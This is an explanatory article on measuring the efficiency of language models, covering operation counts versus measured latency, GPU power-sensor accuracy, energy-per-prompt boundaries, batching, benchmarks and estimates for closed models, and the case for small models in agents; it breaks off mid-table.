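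Asperti and colleagues attribute the difference to parallelism, since a GPU can process many positions at once. Their own timings suggest that memory matters as well. Multiplying the numbers of input and output channels (the values stored at each position) gives the number of weights in each of the convolutions they timed:

| Positions | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163.8 | 6.39 |
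| 2 | 81.9 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 0.45 |

The time falls almost exactly in proportion to the number of weights, as we would expect if the chip spent most of its time reading weights from memory. The H100 does this during a single request to Llama 3 8B.

Asperti and colleagues wanted to repair the operation count and keep using it. Their corrected figure, α-FLOPs, multiplies the count by a factor:

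α = [(S_K + β × (S − S_K)) / S]^γ

S is the number of positions in the image, K is the width in pixels of the patch the layer processes around each position, and S_K is a minimum size that grows slowly with K and equals 1 when K is 1. The researchers fit β and γ to timings from a particular chip. On their laptop, the fit for layers with K = 1 gave β = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. With 16 positions, the factor is 0.083, so the layer is counted as having a twelfth of its nominal operations. This is close to the measured result, in which the layer took about a fourteenth of the dense layer's time.

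It did not transfer well to newer hardware. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU that ran the layers about ten times faster. They confirmed the original finding that layers with equal operation counts can take very different times. In one test, layers with 150 channels needed 2.25 times as many operations as layers with 100, so they should have taken longer. But once K passed 19, their time dropped abruptly from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, and they became faster than the 100-channel layers.

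The formula predicted times well in the simplest experiment but underestimated them in most of the others. In the worst case, the error was 82 percent of the range of measured times. Barba Roque and Cruz also tested every layer size in a range where the original study had sampled about 30, and found that time rises in jumps. In one experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20 percent faster than the others. The formula can't account for this difference because it leaves out the number of channels.

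The negative result is less certain than the positive one. The Bologna team published its measurements but not its code for timing the layers or fitting the formula, and it did not name the software library it used. Its published prediction code also multiplies every result by an unexplained 0.0375. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at the missing details, so the formula may have failed partly because their set-up differed. They doubt, however, that any formula could cover all the special cases that chips and libraries introduce. If they are right, anyone who wants to know how long a layer takes has to run it.

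### A larger language model that uses less energy

The best-known case among language models compares two models from the Pythia research family. Pythia-410M has 405 million parameters in 24 layers, each 1,024 values wide, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Pythia-1B has 1,012 million parameters in 16 layers, each 2,048 values wide. By either operation or parameter count, the 1B model should take about two and a half times the resources to run.

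Argerich and Patiño Martínez (2024), in *Measuring and improving the energy efficiency of large language models inference*, measured the energy use of several language models and examined the effects of size, number of layers and vocabulary. They found that Pythia-1B was faster than Pythia-410M, a smaller model, and used less energy per token. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, report the explanation that the chip has to work through the layers in sequence, and the smaller model has eight more layers.

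Better serving software and more simultaneous users reduced the anomaly but did not remove it. In *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, Pronk and Zhao (2025) ran seven Pythia models on a system designed for heavy traffic and sent each one 100 requests at once. Energy per request rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, except that the 410M and 1B models used roughly the same amount. With batching, the 1B model no longer used less energy than the 410M model, but based on parameter count it should have used much more.

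The Pythia pair shows that a parameter count can rank two models wrongly, even within one family, but one pair can't show that this is common. In Zähl and colleagues' tests of 2026-era models, the smaller ones mostly used less energy per token.

Which model is faster can also depend on the phase of inference. *Small Language Models*, a 2024 survey that timed models on consumer devices, found that Pythia-1.4B was slower in prefill than several models with 1.5 to 1.8 billion parameters, but faster than them in decode. It also found that decode time followed model size much more closely than prefill time did.

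Depth still affects the speed of current models, including very large ones. Erdil calculates that when a large model runs on many GPUs, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to the number of layers and to the two-thirds power of their width. Halving the layers while widening them enough to keep the parameter count constant would therefore cut that minimum by about 37 percent. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports a similar comparison at 285 billion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips. A version with 45 wider layers had lower latency and higher throughput than one with 60 narrower layers, at similar total and active parameter counts.

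Developers still have a good reason to build deep models. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with the same number of operations and about a billion parameters each, excluding the vocabulary tables. The one with 36 layers performed consistently better than the one with 9. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) found that deeper models generally gave better accuracy for their parameter count, but that the best depth depended on the latency target. A developer who considers only parameter count will tend to build a deeper model than a user who needs fast responses would want.

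### Why researchers still count, and what the critics want reported

Dehghani and colleagues point out that measured time and energy depend on the software and "even programming skill" as well as the chip. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) found in *Understanding Efficiency* that numerical precision, batching and request scheduling could change the same model's energy use by orders of magnitude. An energy figure is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the set-up.

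The choice of software can even determine whether a study finds a difference between models. Argerich and Patiño Martínez found a 47 percent gap in energy efficiency between models of about 3 billion parameters. Pronk and Zhao compared four models of that size and found hardly any difference. They used different serving software from the earlier study and measured energy per request instead of per token, and they couldn't say which change was responsible. They acknowledge that a reader may ask whether they measured the models or the software.

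An operation count avoids all of this, and researchers can calculate it without running the model. Barba Roque and Cruz say that papers on language models still rely on operation counts because they are so convenient. Dehghani and colleagues accept that the different figures usually agree within one family of models, so one of them may be enough, although their deep and wide Vision Transformers are an exception.

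I don't think these advantages answer the objection, because a number can be reproducible and still rank two models wrongly on what a user pays for.

The critics therefore want researchers to report more figures, but none proposes dropping the operation count. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available cost indicator. Since nobody can test a model on all hardware, they also ask researchers to limit efficiency claims to the set-up they used. *The Framework Tax* recommends naming the framework and hardware platform. Barba Roque and Cruz, after guessing at another team's settings, also want the complete code and data and the library and driver versions.

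## How energy, memory and latency are measured

Critics of operation counts want researchers to publish measured time and energy as well. To measure energy, a researcher must decide which sensor to trust, which part of a run to count, which equipment to include and what to divide the total by. Two careful teams can therefore publish very different energy figures for the same model.

### From a power sensor to energy per answer

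Most recent NVIDIA GPUs have a power sensor on the circuit board. Current passes through a resistor, a monitoring chip measures the voltage across it, and the driver reports the result in watts. *Computing Within Limits* (2024) gives the basic method for calculating the energy used by a CPU, a GPU and their memory, which is to read the power at short intervals, multiply each reading by the length of the interval, and add up the results. For example, readings of 600, 640 and 620 watts, each covering a tenth of a second, give 60 + 64 + 62 = 186 joules.

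Measurements should exclude the first batches of a run, which take extra time while the software reserves memory and compiles code. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) ran up to 20 batches before measuring. They then processed 1,024 examples and averaged three runs.

A serving system also has an untypical start and finish, when its batches are smaller than usual. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, count only the steady state in between, when the batch is at its maximum size:

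energy per answer = (energy in the steady state / tokens generated in the steady state) × average tokens per answer

Suppose a GPU running a full batch draws 650 watts for 60 seconds and generates 2,500 tokens per second. It uses 39,000 joules for 150,000 tokens, or 0.26 joules per token, so a 400-token answer uses 104 joules (0.029 watt-hours). If the run also includes 20 seconds at the start and 20 at the finish, when the GPU draws 400 watts and generates 500 tokens per second, the average over the whole run is 0.32 joules per token, about a quarter more.

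The lower figure applies to a service that is busy all day. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) warns that published benchmarks often reflect such steady use, while a company running its own machines may have uneven demand and long idle periods. Such a company's energy per token could be well above even the higher figure.

The last step is to divide the measured energy by the number of tokens, which researchers count in two ways. Some count only the tokens in the answer, while others also count those in the prompt. If a 2,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer uses 400 joules, the first method gives 2 joules per token and the second gives 0.18. Chung, Liu and colleagues prefer energy per answer because some models produce longer answers than others. In their tests, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36 percent longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B,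 and energy per token does not reflect that difference.

### How accurate the readings are

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked those they had at hand against an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 watts, but the researchers found an error of roughly 5 percent, which can reach 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. The error is nearly constant for any one card, so it can distort comparisons between cards but hardly affects a comparison of two models on the same card.

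The timing of the power sensor's readings causes larger errors. On the A100 and H100 GPUs, the sensor updates its reading every 100 milliseconds but measures power during only 25 of them. If a job's power rises and falls at a similar rate, the sensor may measure mostly the peaks or mostly the troughs. The H100's default setting reports an average over the past second, so the reading for a short job partly reflects whatever ran before it.

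Yang and colleagues ran nine programs once each and used the sensor's readings without correction. The energy figures were wrong by 39 percent on average and by up to 70 percent. To reduce the error, they repeat the program 32 times or for at least five seconds, with short pauses that shift it relative to the sensor's window. They do this in four separate trials. They then discard the readings taken while the power was still rising and move the rest back in time to match the activity. This cut the average error to about 5 percent, which is the error of the sensor itself.

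Running a language-model benchmark for minutes under a steady load avoids most of the timing problem, but testing a single short request does not. Newer hardware doesn't necessarily give better readings. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, Yang and colleagues found that one of the two "GPU" power readings included the CPU and covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity.

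### Software that estimates the rest

Many researchers measure energy with a program such as CodeCarbon, which reads GPU power from NVIDIA's sensor and adds figures for the CPU and memory. The sensor's errors carry over into the total, and CodeCarbon estimates the power of any component it can't read. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) ran several such tools on the same training jobs and got different energy figures. CodeCarbon's figure also depended on whether the user had set it to track the whole machine or only the program being tested.

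A cruder method multiplies running time by the chip's rated maximum power. Few programs keep a chip at its maximum, so this nearly always overestimates the energy used. The worst estimate in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* was 4.1 times too high, for CodeGemma 2B on an H100. That model has only about 2 billion parameters, so the method can miss much of the energy saved by running a small model.

Estimates based on operation counts err in the other direction, and Fernandez and colleagues found that they were much too low. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It gives an H100's energy use as 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from memory. At those rates, one token of Llama 3 8B takes 0.008 joules for the arithmetic and 1.5 joules for reading the 16 GB of weights. Delavande and colleagues measured 7.6 joules for a similar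 model whose weights take up twice as much memory. Reading those weights would take about 3 joules, so more than half of the measured energy would have gone to everything else, including the power the chip draws while it waits.

Vartziotis and colleagues' own estimator accounts for memory reads as well as arithmetic, which makes it more realistic than an operation count alone. But they assume six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training. Inference takes about two, so the estimator could overstate the energy used to process long prompts, where arithmetic matters most.

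Peter Henderson and colleagues made an early case for standard energy reporting in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning* (2020). According to *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022), they suspected that many researchers left out energy use because the data was difficult to collect. So they released experiment-impact-tracker, a program that records energy use, computation and estimated carbon emissions during an experiment. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that researchers can add the program with only a short change to their existing code.

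### What the figure includes

The measurement boundary determines which hardware and which periods count. The narrowest boundary in common use covers only the active chip. Wider ones add the host CPU and memory that feed the chip, then the idle machines that a company keeps ready for surges in demand, and then cooling and power conversion losses. Engineers measure this last overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. The widest boundaries also include manufacturing the hardware.

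The most detailed production figures come from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered the power supplies of the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 watt-hours:

| Part | Watt-hours per prompt |
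|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 |
| CPU and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips. To approximate a typical benchmark, the team also counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 watt-hours. The total is 2.4 times as high because it covers more equipment and includes the less efficient data centres.

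The study leaves out training, external networks and users' own devices. It includes hardware manufacturing only in its carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt, where it accounts for about a third of the total. That figure is also lower because it counts the clean power Google buys. At the average carbon intensity of the local grids, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, the electricity for one prompt would emit about 0.08 grams instead of 0.02.

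The "median" of 0.24 watt-hours is actually one model's average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model behind the assistant, ranked the models by it and took the one that served the middle prompt. They avoided an overall average because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Those prompts still add to the assistant's total energy use, so multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would not give that total.

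Google did not publish the length of the prompts or name the models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. It reported that the median energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly through changes to the models, so the figure from May 2025 may already be far out of date. Google does not seem to have published a newer one. In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group, an advisory firm, still based its estimates for Gemini on this study.

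### Batch size and the length of the text

For illustration, a chip serving many users at once might draw 700 watts and generate 3,000 tokens per second in total. A 500-token answer then uses a sixth of a second of the chip's time and 117 joules, or about 0.03 watt-hours. With a single user, the chip might draw 400 watts and generate 150 tokens per second. The same answer then takes 3.3 seconds and uses 1,333 joules, or about 0.37 watt-hours, which is about 11 times as much energy even though the chip draws less power.

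Measurements show that batching requests saves energy, although the additional savings shrink as the batch grows. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) found that going from one request to eight cut energy per token by more than 80 percent in nearly every case. If eight requests together used only as much energy as one, the saving would be 87.5 percent. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) used small models to extract information from document pages. With Qwen3-8B, energy fell from 39.5 milliwatt-hours per page to 9.8 at a batch of 10, and then only to 6.9 at a batch of 60.

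Long answers also raise the energy per token, because their larger KV caches limit the batch. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, at the largest batch that each task allowed:

| | Ordinary conversation | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
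| Joules per token | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |

With the batch set to 128 for both tasks, conversation took 0.209 joules per token. The longer texts therefore raise the energy per token by a factor of about 1.5, and the smaller batch raises it by a further factor of about 1.4. Most of the 23-fold gap in energy per answer comes from writing 11 times as many tokens. As expected, the gap is far larger than the average factor of 3.7 in Yang and Armour's more closely matched comparison, because it reflects a harder task as well as reasoning mode.

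A model with fewer parameters doesn't always use less energy, because memory limits the batch, the number of requests it can process together. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small has 7 billion, but Mini's cache takes three times as much memory. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that Small could use less energy than Mini as the batch grew, because Mini ran out of memory first.

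The effect of adding GPUs also depends on memory. Fernandez and colleagues spread Llama 3.1 8B, which already fitted on one GPU, over four GPUs for one request at a time. This cut latency by 61 percent but raised energy use by 55 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B barely fits on one H100, so Chung and colleagues could run batches of only 64. With two H100s they could run batches of 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68 percent.

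Prompt length affects energy use less than answer length in most uses. Fernandez and colleagues found that decode took most of the energy except when answers were very short, as in classification. For small batches of short prompts, prefill took about the same energy regardless of length, because the chip had spare capacity. Energy began to rise with length once prompts exceeded about 128 tokens.

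Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, combined the two lengths in one formula. With n tokens of prompt and m tokens of answer, it amounts to:

total energy = (f + d × n + b × n²) + m × (a + c × n + e × m)

The constants a to f are fitted for each model. The first bracket covers prefill, where attention computation grows with the square of n. The second bracket is the average energy of one decode step, which grows with the length of the text already in the cache. For models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100, the formula predicted energy per token with an average error of about 1.8 percent.

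Dividing the total by m gives the energy per answer token. This is higher for short answers, because the energy of the prompt is spread over few tokens, and for long answers, because each step reads a larger cache. It is lowest when the answer is √(P / e) tokens long, where P is the whole first bracket. The best combination of lengths in the study used 33 times less energy per token than the worst.

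Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues suggest that operators could aim for the efficient lengths. This is a good reason to cut an overlong prompt but not to lengthen an answer, because writing 200 more words when one is enough raises total energy even though it lowers the energy per token.

### Waiting time and peak memory

Time to first token is how long a user waits before the answer starts. It includes any queueing time and all of prefill, so long prompts increase it. Inter-token latency is the time between one token and the next during decode. An answer that starts after half a second and adds a token every 20 milliseconds reaches 500 tokens after about 10.5 seconds.

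If 100 users share the illustrative chip's throughput of 3,000 tokens per second, each gets a token every 33 milliseconds and a 500-token answer in about 17 seconds, not counting prefill. A user alone on the chip gets a token every 7 milliseconds and the answer in 3.3 seconds. The shared service uses an eleventh of the energy per answer but takes five times as long.

Whether the delay matters depends on the task. Thirty tokens per second is about 22 words per second, much faster than people read, so someone chatting would hardly notice the delay. Chung, Liu and colleagues point out that a programmer can usually use code only once it is complete, so the total time matters more. Their benchmark lets a user set a latency limit and recommends the lowest-energy configuration that meets it.

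A strict latency limit can change which hardware is more efficient. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons at equal latency limits. But when tokens had to arrive at least every 50 milliseconds, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 53 percent less energy on two H100s than on one B200. The two H100s could meet the limit with a batch size of 128, while the B200 had to use 64.

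Peak memory is the most memory a model occupies during a run, and it determines whether the model fits on a device. It consists of the weights, the KV cache and a smaller working space for intermediate results. For Llama 3 8B at 16 bits, the weights and cache together take about 33 GB with either 32 conversations of 4,000 tokens each at once or a single conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly twice the weights alone. Peak memory should therefore be reported with the precision, text length and batch size.

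The serving software also affects this figure. vLLM, a widely used serving program, stores the cache in small blocks that need not be adjacent in memory, which wastes less space and allows larger batches. It also reserves most of the GPU's memory at startup, so measured memory use can reflect what the program has reserved rather than what the model needs.

### What the benchmarks hold fixed

A shared benchmark removes some of these differences by fixing part of the set-up. AI Energy Score, hosted by Hugging Face, runs every model on H100 GPUs, one request at a time, and measures only GPU energy. It converts the result into a star rating, which, according to Hugging Face, compares models within one task and, for text generation, within one of three size classes. A large model can therefore have more stars than a small one while using more energy.

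ML.ENERGY, the benchmark of Chung, Liu and colleagues, is meant to reproduce a busy service. It fixes the serving software and the sets of requests while varying the batch size and the number of chips. It counts only GPU energy, on the grounds that GPUs account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power.

*MLPerf Power* (2024) describes an industry standard of the same name that covers systems from microwatts to megawatts. Companies choose their own hardware and software but must run a given model to a given accuracy.

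| Benchmark | Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Type of chip, batch of one, test data | Model | GPU |
| ML.ENERGY | Serving software, requests, steady state | Model, type and number of chips, batch size | GPU |
| MLPerf Power | Model, test data, accuracy target | Hardware, software | Whole system |

How a benchmark is run can affect measured energy more than which model it tests. For Llama 3.1 70B, AI Energy Score reported an average of 1.72 watt-hours per query, while a recent version of ML.ENERGY reported a median of 0.04 watt-hours. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) attribute the higher figure to the lack of batching and serving software. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so the 43-fold gap does not isolate the effect of batching.

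Chung and colleagues object that a batch size of one leaves the GPU mostly idle and makes the results unrepresentative. That is true for large commercial services, but a person running a model on their own computer sends one request at a time. A batch size of one represents their use better, although few such people own an H100. MLPerf Power is the best of the three for choosing a machine, but because it tests only a few models, it is the least useful for choosing a model.

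Individual studies are less consistent than the benchmarks. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 studies in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* and found that researchers often did not evaluate energy, latency and accuracy together consistently. Readers therefore may not be able to tell whether a reported energy saving came with lower speed or quality.

### Estimating models that outsiders can't measure

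Users of GPT, Claude or Gemini can count tokens and time the answers, but they can't read the sensors on the provider's chips. Estimates of these models' energy use have varied widely. In 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT query used about 3 watt-hours. Epoch AI later estimated roughly 0.3 watt-hours for GPT-4o, assuming newer hardware, a more efficient model and shorter answers. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average query used 0.34 watt-hours but did not explain what that figure included.

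Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, estimate the energy of a query from a whole server:

energy per query = PUE × server power × answer tokens / tokens per second

Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7,000 watts in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and generates 2,300 tokens per second. A 300-token answer then uses about 1,100 joules, or 0.30 watt-hours.

The real values for closed models were unknown, so the estimate used 10,000 random combinations of plausible values. These assumed that server power averaged about 70 percent of the maximum, PUE mostly lay between 1.05 and 1.40, and the median answer had 300 tokens. The speeds came from NVIDIA's tests of open models. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median estimate was 0.31 watt-hours per answer, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60. With a median answer of 5,000 tokens, as in reasoning mode,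 the estimate rose to 3.91 watt-hours.

Tests on open models give the method some support. The method estimated 0.39 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, with half the estimates between 0.19 and 0.68, and two measurements came to 0.21. Those measurements probably cover only GPUs, so they should be somewhat lower than the estimate. Agreement with Google's 0.24 and Altman's 0.34 is weaker evidence, because neither figure was published with the answer length or model size.

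The median is also a poor basis for estimating total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 watt-hours per query, more than twice their median. The total is higher because long answers raise the average and because it includes an extra 31 percent for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. Their median leaves out that 31 percent, whereas Google's figure per query includes idle machines.

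Elsworth and colleagues report that EcoLogits, an open-source calculator, estimated between 1.83 and 6.95 watt-hours for a reply of only 50 tokens, at least seven times Google's figure for its median prompt. The estimate is higher even though, according to an overview by the G7 French Presidency (2026), EcoLogits excludes training, networks and users' devices.

In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating how much energy closed models use. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, while varying the hardware, batch size and serving method. CLEER matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar, and estimates the closed model's energy use from the measured power use of those open models. Gemini needs a different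 method because Google runs it on its own TPU chips, whose energy use outsiders can't measure.

CLEER has a better experimental basis than estimates that guess a model's size, but it still assumes that the models it compares match. A provider can make a model respond faster by using more chips or smaller batches, both of which can raise its energy use, and an outsider sees only the speed. The group also adjusts its estimates to fit the few figures that providers have published, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm CLEER's estimates or the published figures.

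Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assigns every model the same number of tokens, so it doesn't account for some models writing more than others. Its default settings, which users can change, assume a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Google reported a PUE of 1.09, and its carbon figure for Gemini used 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after clean-power purchases. These two differences alone make the dashboard's carbon estimate for the same computation about nine times as high as Google's.

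The group has a commercial interest in the subject because it benefits when companies need estimates that providers don't publish. Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, reports that the group advises companies that struggle to measure the impact of their AI use. It offers them energy figures for specific models and plans a data feed. Its founders, Boris Gamazaychikov and Sasha Luccioni, also co-created AI Energy Score. Outsiders can check some of the group's work because it has published its technical report, data and code.

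## The case for small models

People who recommend small models for their energy use tend to merge three claims: that a small model uses less energy per token, that it is good enough for most requests, and that switching to small models lowers the energy use of a whole service. None of these claims implies the others. Lower energy use per token doesn't help if the answer is wrong, and a service can move most of its requests to a small model while the rest still use most of the energy.

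### Small models inside agents

The best-known case for small models concerns agents, which are programs that use a language model to work towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models are capable enough for most of the calls an agent makes to a language model, suit that work better than large ones, and cost less. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters.

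The argument for small models starts from how few of a model's abilities an agent uses. Suppose a shop's agent reads thousands of emails a day and must return each customer's order number and reason for complaint. Most of a large model's knowledge is irrelevant to this job. The output also has to follow a fixed format, because another program reads it. A small model trained on only that format may make fewer mistakes than a general model trained on many.

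Belcak and colleagues cite results from the developers of small models as evidence that these models are capable. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at common-sense reasoning and writing code while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o at calling tools.

Small models also take less compute to adapt. Belcak and colleagues say that fine-tuning one (training it further on examples of a particular job) takes only a few GPU-hours, and that an agent produces suitable examples as it runs. Developers would record the agent's calls, remove private data, group similar calls, and fine-tune a small model for each group, using roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They would keep a large model for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

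Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 60 percent of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these judgements on the kinds of call each agent makes, and did not test whether the agents still worked after swapping in small models.

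In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) apply the argument to a design in which a small model attempts each call, software checks the format of its output, and a large model takes over if the small one is too uncertain or keeps failing the check. They would still use a large model for complex repairs across a large codebase, questions that need broad knowledge a search can't supply, and safety-critical decisions in unfamiliar situations.

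### Where the cost ratio comes from

Belcak and colleagues say that serving a model with 7 billion parameters, rather than one with 70 to 175 billion, cuts latency, energy use and the number of operations by a factor of 10 to 30. They cite a survey of small models and three web articles, one from a company called Invisible Technologies, and did not measure this themselves.

The ratio is about right for the number of operations. At two operations per parameter for each token, the larger models need 10 to 25 times as many as the smaller ones. Energy and latency also depend on the hardware, software and batch size, so a single ratio can't describe them.

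The comparison also depends on the large model being dense. Yang and Armour list OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 117 billion parameters, of which only 5.1 billion are active. The model therefore needs fewer operations per token than a dense model with 7 billion parameters, although it takes up far more memory.

Sharma and Mehta also claim a 10- to 30-fold saving. In their comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters has about a ninth of a large model's cost per successful task. But they describe the values as "representative" and tell readers to fill in their own measurements, so the comparison can't independently support the claimed ratio.

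The position paper came from NVIDIA, though its authors present the views as their own. NVIDIA's commercial interest is mixed, because it sells chips both for data centres that run large models and for personal computers that run small ones. Some of the evidence is also NVIDIA's own, including two of the model families the paper praises and the serving software it cites in answer to one objection.

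### The objections they answer

Critics of small models say that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that the research behind this view compares models with the same architecture and no fine-tuning, whereas developers can design a small model differently and train it for the task. They add that agents already break problems into simple parts, and that a small model can write out more reasoning steps when it needs to. However, writing out more steps uses more energy, which offsets part of the saving from using a small model.

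A second objection is that large shared services have economies of scale. A provider can keep a general model busy with all kinds of requests, but a specialist model may sit idle between the few requests it suits. A company that runs its own models must also pay for machines and staff. Belcak and colleagues accept that this view is valid and that the answer varies by case. They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models, but say the "jury is still out".

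They also acknowledge that large models have a head start. By their account, the industry has invested an estimated $57 billion in infrastructure to serve them, and much of its engineering effort goes into improving that approach. This could explain why developers keep using large models, but it isn't evidence of which kind uses less energy.

### Specialised models and general ones

Before agents became a common use of language models, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) used energy measurements to make a similar case for specialised models in *Power Hungry Processing*. They ran 88 models on 10 tasks and 30 datasets, using A100 GPUs. Each model processed 1,000 inputs from a dataset one at a time, and they repeated each run ten times. Energy per 1,000 inputs averaged 2 watt-hours for classifying text, 47 for generating text and 2,907 for generating images.

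The researchers also tested eight general-purpose models from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families on text classification, question answering and summarisation. These models used orders of magnitude more energy than specialised models on a variety of tasks, even when the researchers controlled for the number of parameters. A specialised classifier chooses among a few labels, while a generative model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary.

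The gap therefore came largely from specialisation. Across the study, the type of task explained more of the variation in emissions than model size did. Later papers sometimes conflate specialisation with size. For instance, *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) summarises the result as a gap between "larger models" and "smaller task-specific ones".

The absolute figures are now mainly of historical interest. The text generators wrote only ten tokens per input, so 47 watt-hours per 1,000 inputs is about 17 joules per token, including the idle power of the machine's seven other GPUs. Chung and colleagues reported about 0.15 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B, running on a newer chip with a batch size of 512.

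A recent comparison suggests that specialised models can still save a lot of energy. *ADAPT* (2026) tested 20 models on choosing which of 14 services should handle a request. Fourteen of the models were retrieval models, which score how well a text matches a query, and the other six were general language models. The most accurate general model, Qwen3 32B, was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a retrieval model with 4 billion parameters but used about 50 times as much energy. Another retrieval model was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (72 percent versus 66 percent) and used less than a third of the energy.

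Specialisation doesn't always help, though. *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) compared models on programming tasks. Nearly all those on the Pareto frontier were general-purpose, and none was a dense model specialised for code. Qwen3 4B, a small, recent general-purpose model, was consistently more accurate than the others, including larger ones, and used less energy.

### How many requests small models can answer

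*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the demand for AI could move from data centres to people's own computers. The revised version covers more than 20 models on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and SambaNova. It uses just over a million queries, about half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning questions. It defines a local model as one with up to 20 billion active parameters. That includes GPT-OSS-120B, which fits on a high-end Mac with 128 GB of memory but is much larger than the models Belcak and colleagues would call small.

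At least one local model gave a good answer to 88.7 percent of the queries. An answer to a reasoning question counted as good if it was correct, and a chat answer did if another language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

To reach 88.7 percent in practice, a system would have to predict correctly which local model would succeed on each query. Testing many models raises the figure even if none of them is very good. If 20 models each independently picked one of ten options at random, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time. The results for single models are more realistic for someone who installs only one. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3 percent of the queries well, and Qwen3-14B about 60 percent.

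The results also depend heavily on the type of query. The best local model succeeded on 88.9 percent of chat prompts but only 64.9 percent of the main set of reasoning questions. GPT-5, one of the strongest models available when the study began, scored 81.9 percent on the chat prompts and 82.9 percent on the reasoning questions. Small models looked good enough for most ordinary chat in 2025, but much less so for technical questions. None of the queries included follow-ups, and nearly half of the chat prompts concerned the arts, entertainment, sport or media.

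Local models have improved quickly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues paired the best local model of each year with a leading chip for running it:

| Year | Model and chip | Queries answered well (%) | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8×7B, NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2 | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7 | 0.00180 |
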